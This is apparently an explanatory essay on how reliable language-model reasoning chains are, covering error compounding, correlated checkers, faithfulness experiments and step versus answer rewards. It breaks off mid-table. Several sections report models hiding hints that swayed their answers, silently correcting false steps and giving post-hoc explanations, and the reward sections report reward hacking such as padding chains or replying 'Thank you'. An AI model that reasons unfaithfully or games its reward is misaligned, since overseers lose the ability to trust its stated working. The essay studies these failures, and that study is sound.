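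The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer comes up only 40% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead reduces its chance of winning to 16%. Towers of Hanoi is also unusually well suited to voting because its steps are tiny and uniform, votes can be checked for an exact match, and the researchers supplied the division into steps. In the machine example, voting would almost certainly fix a wrong result for 12 × 7,500. But if the firm's notes were ambiguous and most samples read them as eight months of maintenance, voting would produce $60,000 with high confidence.

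A procedure that uses less computation generates a step, checks it and tries again if the step fails the check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that extra attempts make this procedure less likely to get stuck but do not make the accepted steps more reliable. If a model gets 99% of steps right and its checker passes every right step and half of the wrong ones, about 0.5% of accepted steps are wrong, however many attempts the system allows. A 100-step chain then has a 60% chance of containing no errors. Under the paper's assumptions, guaranteeing a 95% chance requires that fewer than about one accepted step in 1,950 be wrong.

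### Shared blind spots

Adding more checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose each checker catches 90% of the errors it can detect, but no checker can detect a tenth of all errors because the models learned the same misconception from similar text. One checker misses 19% of errors, two together miss 10.9%, and three miss 10.1%. Adding more checkers can't bring the share below 10%. If three checkers each missed 19% independently, together they would miss only 0.7%.

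Correlation gives a way to measure this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out the standard formula for N voters who are each right with probability p, when the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

By this measure, N voters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth only N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69.

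A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Choosing better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If an overseer asks three leading models to check a chain and none objects, that is weaker evidence that the chain is correct than three independent checks would give.

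### How far the compounding argument holds

With no repair and 99% accuracy per step, a model would have less than one chance in a billion of completing 2,176 steps correctly. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up that many dictionary entries in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one lasting error in 9,750 steps. The pessimistic version of the argument is therefore wrong about how soon chains fail, but right that a constant rate of lasting errors, however low, will spoil a long enough chain. Adding listed numbers is also easier than most work for which a firm would want a long chain.

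The repair rate for natural errors is the largest unknown. A model that is 99% accurate per step makes four mistakes on average in a 400-step chain. If it repairs 90% of them, as the experiments with planted errors might suggest, the chance that at least one lasting error remains is 33%. If it repairs only half, the chance is 87%. The model has already missed the errors that remain in a finished chain, so if it checks the chain again, it will probably catch a smaller share of them than the repair rate would suggest.

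## Whether the written step produced the answer

Correcting step 3 of the machine chain reverses the advice that follows from the written steps. This does not establish that the $60,000 led the model to advise buying, because a language model can reach an answer through computation that never appears in its text.

### Faithfulness and correctness

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. A chain can be correct without being faithful, and faithful without being correct. Four versions of the machine chain show the combinations:

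| | The written steps produced the advice | Something else produced the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All steps correct | Step 3 gives $90,000, the later steps use it, and the model advises against buying. | Step 3 gives $90,000 and the model advises against buying, but only because the director's question mentioned that the board dislikes the idea. |
| Step 3 wrong | Step 3 gives $60,000, the later steps use it, and the model advises buying. | Step 3 gives $60,000, but the model reports a loss of $29,195, which follows only from $90,000. |

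In the bottom-right case, the answer doesn't depend on the false step, so correcting that step doesn't change the answer. The top-right case is more troublesome because every written step is correct when checked, but the remark that determined the answer is missing from the working.

An overseer can check from the text alone whether a step is correct, but whether the step is faithful, meaning that it helped produce the answer, depends on what happened inside the model. Researchers mostly infer faithfulness by changing the written reasoning or the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

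### Cutting the chain short and planting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of reasoning after every sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives the same answer without the remaining sentences, those sentences probably played no part in it. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but changed it more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

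The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. A changed answer like this shows that the model used the written reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the reasoning or corrected the mistake.

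In two further tests, replacing the chain with rows of dots gave the model extra tokens to compute with but did not raise its accuracy, and rewording the chain left accuracy about the same. This suggests that the benefit came from the content of the sentences rather than the extra tokens or the exact wording.

Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and rose as the sums got harder. Lanham and colleagues couldn't independently observe the model's internal reasoning, so their tests could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but couldn't confirm that a chain was faithful.

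### Hints that go unmentioned

Another approach biases the question without changing the chain. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains contained other reasons for the answers and no mention of the pattern.

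In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, using hints that pointed to an answer. According to Jia and Mu's summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an adapted version with six kinds of hint, including the opinion of a Stanford professor and information from unauthorised access to an answer key. Each hint points to a wrong option chosen at random. The wording differs from the earlier test, and one hint now includes an explicit instruction to use the leaked information, so the two studies' acknowledgement rates aren't directly comparable.

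*Unspoken Hints* (2025) applies the idea to problems with numerical answers. The hint gives the answer either directly or as an equation with two or four operations. This version is closest to an overseer's worry that a model could write a page of working but take its final number from a hint in the question.

A chain that omits a hint can still contribute to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes chains that fail the hint test and replaces each one with three dots. If the answer then changes, the chain counts as faithful, because the answer depended on it. The hint test checks only whether the chain mentions the hint. An overseer would want to know both results, because a chain can include a calculation the model needed and still omit the hint that influenced it.

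### Contradictions in ordinary use

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave better without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains in questions without such hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and asked a model each question ten times, separately from its partner.

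Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it should have answered yes by the same reasoning, but it answered no in 63% of attempts. In one of them, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning between continents. Each chain of reasoning seems plausible by itself, so the contradiction is visible only when the two are compared.

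Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Some of these pairs may not be a sign of unfaithfulness, because a change in wording can lead a model to recall different facts. In 18% of unfaithful pairs, though, the typical model used the same facts for both questions and changed only its argument.

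They found a second kind of unfaithfulness in answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but a single failed trial can't establish it, and the text doesn't show how the model reached it.

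### Errors corrected in silence

A model may also write a false step and then continue as if it had written the correct one. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o let y stand for the number in the basket and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, then reached the right answer without mentioning the change.

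Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, had already found that models sometimes acknowledge an error when they recover from it and sometimes recover silently. Models recovered more often overall when the error was obvious or the evidence for the right answer was stronger, but these factors affected the two kinds of recovery differently, which suggests separate mechanisms. The experiments by Phan and colleagues also suggest silent recovery, since reasoning models often answered correctly without correcting a planted mistake.

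Silent correction is rarer when no error has been planted, and the evidence for it is weaker than some accounts imply. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites a case from Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model gave a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later used the correct 13, and it describes such errors as frequent in multi-step mathematics. However, Arcuschin and colleagues report them in at most 0.12% of correct answers from five models on school mathematics, and in 0.4% to 2.1% on harder competition-style problems. They report no evidence of silent correction beyond cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

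Memory would explain these cases, since a model that remembers the answer can reach it despite writing a false step. Memory would help little with a new question about one firm's machine. Some of the flagged errors also barely count as errors. In one, the model wrote that someone should stand at least a foot beyond the reach of a dragon's flames, but it never used that remark.

### Looking inside the model

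Researchers use tracing to try to observe the computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a second model that approximately reproduces its internal activity using 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then tested the explanation by suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model.

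When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools (add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens), which is correct but isn't the method it used.

This result concerns an explanation the model gave after answering, so it doesn't show that a chain written before an answer has no effect on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of the mechanism.

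Their other examples include a hidden step that affected the answer. When completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines what happens when Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, writes out its carries. A simple classifier could read the carries from the model's internal activity, but altering that activity to change a carry rarely worked. The better of two methods for swapping activity between problems produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases, and the other never did. Finding a number inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it there.

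Dalton also blocked the model from drawing on particular lines of its own chain. Blocking the line that applied a carry disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random line. Also blocking the previous line, where the model had calculated the carry, disrupted the fully trained model significantly more than blocking a random pair. This disrupted other digits too, so losing the carry may not fully explain the effect. A test that removes one line can therefore make that line seem unused when a neighbouring line contains the same information. In the machine chain, step 4 repeats the $60,000 from step 3, so hiding step 3 alone might change nothing.

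### The last line of the chain

Researchers have found a more basic problem with tests that corrupt a chain. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, ran such a test on school mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. Corrupting the first or middle third of a complete chain did not reduce accuracy. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, which makes it look as if the model works out the answer in the final steps.

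But the first test mostly measured where the chain stated the answer. These chains ended with a sentence like "The answer is 24", and corrupting the last third destroyed it. When Garcia replaced only that sentence with a neutral one and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third caused a drop of 4 percentage points instead of 76.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the last line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers from the same model:

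| Reasoning in the chain | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong | 95% | 2% |

A correct last line almost fully restored accuracy when the reasoning before it was bad, and a wrong last line usually led to a wrong answer even when the reasoning was good. In a related test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong last line every time. In another run with that model, moving the wrong answer to a heading above the question reduced how often the model followed it from 59% to 2%, so the answer's position mattered as well as its content.

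The effect weakens in larger models. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. Garcia tested no larger models, so there is no reason to assume that today's leading models copy a last line this readily. The experiment that removes the line is also harder to interpret for the 7-billion-weight model, because removing the line alone cut its accuracy from 61% to 27%. On the 76 problems it solved both with and without the line, however, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points when the line was present and by only 11 when it was removed.

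A separate distortion occurs when a model is just as accurate from the question alone. Corrupting the chain may then leave the answer unchanged simply because the model didn't need the chain. Garcia therefore proposes first measuring accuracy on the bare question, then recording where the chains state the answer, and finally corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. On chains without an answer line, the last two checks gave the opposite result. Corrupting the first third cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%.

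This may undermine some of the earlier evidence more than the rest. Garcia reran a test modelled on Lanham and colleagues' and reached a different conclusion about position once the answer line was removed, though with other models and questions. The original test with planted mistakes is less affected, because Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, which removed the old answer line. Tests that cut a chain short or replace all of it with three dots are more affected, because they also remove any answer stated at the end. If the model's answer then changes, that may show only that it had been copying the answer from the last line.

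### Easy problems and hard ones

Jia and Mu avoided most of this difficulty by planting an error in one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue from there. They started from chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers and counted how often the error led to a wrong one. With Gemma 2 9B, numerical errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics and 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic.

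The kind of error mattered much less than how difficult the task was for the particular model. False statements in words led to wrong answers in 6.5% of continuations on school mathematics, close to the rate for numerical errors. Numerical errors ranged from adding one to more than doubling the figure, but their size changed the rate by no more than 4 percentage points within a task. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on the same question sets, reached wrong answers from the errors more often.

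Jia and Mu describe the chain as decorative on easy tasks and load-bearing on hard ones, but "decorative" may be too strong. After a corrupted line, the model could still write the correct figures in later lines and use those, so the answer may still have depended on the written work even though one step went unused. The share of cases an AI judge labelled as ignoring the error, rather than correcting it, ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. It was much easier to tell whether the error had led to a wrong answer, and two human annotators agreed on this in all 500 cases they reviewed.

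The pattern was weaker in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which carried few errors through to its answers on any of the three main question sets. Reasoning models also had high recovery rates in other experiments with planted errors. Jia and Mu did not test models with 70 billion weights or more. They also measured only whether the text affects the answer, so a model that ignored a corrupted line could still have described its computation accurately in the original.

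### Whether the reasoning is in the text at all

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should look for reasoning first in the model's hidden states, and that the text is only a partial report of it. Hidden states are the internal activity that passes from layer to layer and token to token. They can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant reasoning, and adjusting a few internal features can improve accuracy without any chain of thought. Wang also considers whether extra computation explains most of the benefit of written steps, since meaningless filler preserves much of that benefit on some tasks. Lanham and colleagues saw no such gain when they used dots as filler, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

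The reply is that a model has to work through a hard calculation in the text, because the calculation needs more computation than the model can do for a single token. Garcia's experiments support this. When Qwen 2.5-3B had to answer school mathematics problems before writing any steps, it was right 1.5% of the time. It was right 14% of the time when stopped after two of its own steps, 27% after three, and 56% when allowed to finish. For most of these problems, the answer was not available at the start, so the steps can't have been written to justify an answer the model already had.

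Wang concedes much of this, arguing for a default assumption and accepting that visible steps can be part of the reasoning itself where a task requires explicit intermediate results. The two positions are then fairly close. Hidden computation produces each line, and the text carries the results to the next. They still differ over how much a model can compute between lines, which probably increases with model size. A current leading model may be able to do internally a sum that a model with 9 billion weights has to write out, but it is much less likely to be able to do a 400-step valuation that way.

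### What an overseer may infer

A wrong line means that the argument as written doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, and the wrong line may not have produced it. The director can get some evidence about whether it did by recalculating. Maintenance of $60,000 gives the reported gain of $109,491 to the dollar, so the model almost certainly used the false figure. If the chain had instead ended with a loss of $29,195, the model would have used the correct $90,000 without writing it down, and the $60,000 would have had no effect. A final figure that follows from neither amount needs a fresh calculation, because the written steps can't justify it.

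If the director checks every step and input and finds no error, it hardly matters whether the chain is faithful, because a sound argument supports its conclusion however the model reached it. But few overseers can check that much. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones, and this applies most strongly to a reader who has checked only a few steps and trusts the rest.

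A written step may also not show the real reason for a choice that is neither true nor false, such as an interest rate. With the correct maintenance bill, a rate of 8% gives a loss of $29,195, while 7% gives a gain of $973. A model could choose 7% because the wording of the question suggested that the director wanted to buy, then present the rate as routine. Checking each line would not expose this, because the arithmetic would be correct. The director could ask again without the hint, or ask whether the firm should keep its present equipment, and see whether the rate or the advice changes. Consistent answers would make this bias less likely, but would not rule out an influence common to every version of the question.

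## Rewarding correct steps instead of correct answers

An overseer would have less to check if models learned to write sound steps. Developers influence the steps through the training reward, which they can give for the final answer or for each step.

### Two errors that cancel

Outcome supervision, in its simplest form, uses this reward:

R_outcome = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

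A simple form of process supervision uses the share of steps that are correct:

R_process = correct steps / total steps

Suppose the model makes the usual mistake in step 3 of the machine chain and a different one in step 2, where it writes that 40,000 × $7.50 is $270,000. Step 4 subtracts $60,000 from $270,000 and gets $210,000, which happens to be the true net saving. The remaining steps are correct, and the chain ends by advising the firm not to buy.

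| Chain | R_outcome | R_process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 1 | 8/8 |
| Step 3 wrong | 0 | 3/8 |
| Steps 2 and 3 wrong, errors cancel | 1 | 6/8 |

(The table counts a step as correct if its figure or advice is true.)

Outcome supervision rewards the lucky chain, including its false lines, as much as the flawless one. Rewarding each step separately would discourage the false lines in both faulty chains, but the totals depend on the marking convention. If every step from the first error onward counts as wrong, the chain with one error scores 2/8 and the lucky chain 1/8, which reverses their order.

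Errors seldom cancel out like this. A model that multiplies badly will usually get wrong answers, so outcome supervision discourages bad multiplication over many problems. Much of the disagreement about the two methods is over how well this averaging works.

### The first comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of the two approaches. The researchers, at DeepMind, used grade-school word problems and a model with 70 billion weights. In the purest outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. The simplest process-based version trained the model to imitate solutions written by people.

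They also trained two kinds of reward model, which score a solution after each step. One learned from final answers and predicted whether the solution would end correctly. The other, a process reward model, learned from human labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

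The two approaches gave similar shares of wrong final answers. Without a reward model, 23.5% of final answers were wrong after training on answers and 22.3% after imitating human solutions. Training on answers needed far less labelling, at most four tokens per question instead of hundreds.

The difference was in the trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. The table shows the results when a reward model chose among 96 solutions:

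| How the model learned | Wrong final answers | Trace error rate (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Human solutions, then checked answers | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Human solutions, then reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| Human solutions, then reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

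The usual summary of the study compares the 12.4% in the first row with the 3.8% in the last. The difference is large, but the ranges overlap. The lower end of each range counts an error only if both raters marked it, and the upper end counts it if either did. The rows between them also make it less clear that rewarding correct steps explains the difference. Models first trained to imitate human solutions had few trace errors regardless of the reward used afterward, and the model with the lowest rate used a reward model trained without step labels.

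One of the trace errors came from a problem asking how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12.

### Why answers can teach step checking

The answer-trained reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, which surprised Uesato and colleagues. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for such a model than working out the final answer internally and comparing it with the one given. This would explain why replacing a direct answer check with a model trained on the same answers cut the trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5% (second row of the table).

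*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar idea by training a language model to judge solutions and rewarding it only when its verdict on the outcome is right. The model writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict, and it gets better at checking individual steps as a by-product.

Uesato and colleagues warned that this may depend on the subject. In mathematics a wrong step seldom helps anyone reach the right answer, but in other subjects bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant rewarded when users report being satisfied might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action on its merits, the assistant would get no reward for the later shift in preferences. Their rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably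 and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

The reward models were also useful without further training. When the system that imitated human solutions declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores from the process reward model, wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### Choosing among finished solutions

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. Their data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. The researchers used labels only up to the first incorrect step. They mostly chose solutions to label that reached a wrong answer but scored well with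 their current process reward model, because each contained a mistake the model had missed. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If the model gave 99% to each of six steps in the lucky machine chain and 5% to each of the two false ones, the chain would score about 0.2%.

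Lightman and colleagues tested reward models by best-of-N selection. A fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. An answer-trained reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process reward model's lead grew with N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

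These results don't isolate the effect of step labels. The two reward models had different training sets, and the answer-trained model's set contained about ten times as many solutions. Answer checking also produces false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. An answer-trained reward model learns to score these highly, so some of its weakness may come from faulty labels rather than from a lack of information about individual steps.

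To separate these causes, the researchers used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. One set learned from the large model's label for each step, another from its label for the whole solution, and a third from a check of the final answer. Whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than answer checks, which suggests that false positives do harm. Step labels worked better still, so showing where an error lies helps even when the whole-solution label already accounts for the reasoning.

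False positives, solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, affect the test as well as the training. Best-of-N selection counts them as successes, so a reward model's score doesn't improve if it picks a sound solution instead. The 78.2% is therefore the share of problems with a correct final answer, and some of those solutions may contain bad arguments.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

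Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions. Using step scores to train that model turned out to be harder. In late 2025, *Escaping the Verifier* described reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the standard way to produce strong reasoning, but noted that it works only where such answers exist. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American math competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that rewarded only answers and layout.

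DeepSeek's researchers had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. The model being trained learns to exploit the reward model. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

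They found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results, but judged the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. They did not conclude that step rewards can't work.

Other researchers have documented the third problem, which they call reward hacking. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the advantage penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single step. In another case it replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. *ScalePRM* (2025) also reports the opposite, with the number of steps growing throughout training when the average step score made up 40% of the reward.

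The formulas themselves help to explain this. A chain with two wrong steps out of eight earns 6/8, or 75%, under R_process. If the model adds twelve trivial but correct steps, it earns 18/20, or 90%, without fixing anything. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a different step reward:

r_t = log(q_t)

Here q_t is the process reward model's probability that step t is correct. Every step now lowers the total score unless the reward model is certain that it is correct. Eight steps at 99% each give a total of log(0.92), so a single vague step at 95% scores higher.

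Attempts to design better step rewards have had mixed results. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports testing several ways to divide a chain into steps, judge the steps and combine step rewards with outcome rewards. None helped at any of three model sizes. Even rewards that seemed plausible each suited only one kind of task.

Reward hacking may not be inevitable, although DeepSeek said it was. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos using software tools. When the weight on the step reward was fixed, that reward kept rising, but the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. The model kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 eased the problem. On one type of task, this schedule improved the score by 0.141 over the untrained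 model, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone. Step rewards may therefore be most useful early in training, before the model has learned to exploit them.

### When answers contain enough information

A theoretical result from 2025 suggests that outcome data may lose less information than people had assumed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considered a set of chains in which each has only a total score. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the right total for every chain, much as a shopper could infer the prices of individual items from enough receipts. They then bound the error when these inferred rewards predict how well some other model would score:

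error ≤ constant × H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) / D)

H is the number of steps, D is the number of chains in the data, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, between the new model's probability of taking a step and that of the model that produced the data. If the data contain almost no examples of a step that the new model often takes, C is huge and the guarantee is useless.

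Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow as a power of the chain's length. Those factors can be large. Going from 8 steps to 400 multiplies the length by 50, and keeping the theorem's bound the same then takes 50³, or 125,000, times as many chains, though real training may need far fewer.

The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards, but an answer check violates this assumption when errors cancel. If each correct step of the machine chain were worth 1/8, the lucky chain's total should be 6/8, but the check gives 1. The method would then spread undeserved credit over the steps.

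*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) examines the same question for the model being trained. If partly correct chains reach the right answer more often than bad ones, answer rewards can teach the intermediate steps efficiently. Without that advantage, learning time can grow exponentially. A weak starting model may also settle on wrong steps because its correct steps too rarely lead to a correct answer.

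### A small test of reward granularity

This may be why step rewards can help a very small model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion weights on grade-school problems, using the same group-based algorithm as DeepSeek. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They combined the two rewards:

R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

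A step counted as correct if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution, and the reward penalised chains much longer than that solution.

| Weight on steps (λ) | Correct final answers | Valid chains, of 45 examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only steps gave the most correct answers, ten points more than rewarding only answers. But under this reward, only 22% of the examined chains were valid, and their lengths differed most from the reference. These results conflict with the paper's abstract, which says that rewarding only steps also gave more valid steps. The model had learned to write many calculations that matched the reference, but it often surrounded them with repetition and contradictions. The chains were much better when the reward also gave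 the answer a little weight.

These are single training runs with no estimate of random variation, and 45 questions is a small sample. The step reward also required a worked solution to every problem, so it used more information than the answer check. The experiment shows that step rewards can raise a weak model's accuracy, but gives little reason to expect them to produce sounder arguments.

### Whether training on answers improves reasoning

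Researchers also disagree about what answer-only training does to a model's reasoning. One common measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. If a model makes G attempts and C of them are right, the usual estimate is

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

Trained models usually do better than their untrained versions on one attempt, but the untrained versions often catch up or overtake them when given many attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

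*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that Pass@K counts lucky guesses as successes. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If four of a model's ten attempts reach the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

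They also proved a result about averages. Let α be the chance that a correct chain leads to the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and p the share of chains that are correct. With a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

correct chains: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed chains: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours correct chains even though nobody checks a step.

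Outcome supervision relies on this averaging, which can be rough. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.25, sound chains have an average advantage of +0.90 and flawed ones −0.30, so the overall direction is right. But half of the chains that reach the right answer are flawed, and each of those has an advantage of +1.11, the same as a sound chain that reaches the right answer.

Wen and colleagues accept that α may not exceed β when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers. Training would then strengthen the bias. The algebra also applies to any property besides sound reasoning that correlates with right answers, and they use it to explain why chains grow longer during training.

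In their experiments, an 8-billion-weight model judged the chains. On two years of AIME problems, a trained 32-billion-weight model scored higher than its untrained version on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier problem sets and absent on one that contained many physics questions. When they repeated the training themselves, the model eventually got most of the easier training questions right, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of its solutions.

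### Auditing the judge

All of this evidence depends on the judge noticing bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (September 2026) tested that assumption in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They made controlled changes to 720 solutions with correct answers and asked three judges whether each version was acceptable. One change replaced a number in the middle of the reasoning with a similar one, such as the same number with two digits swapped. Another replaced only the final answer. A third replaced the answer's value wherever it appeared, so that the reasoning agreed with the wrong result.

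| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by Wen and colleagues' judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
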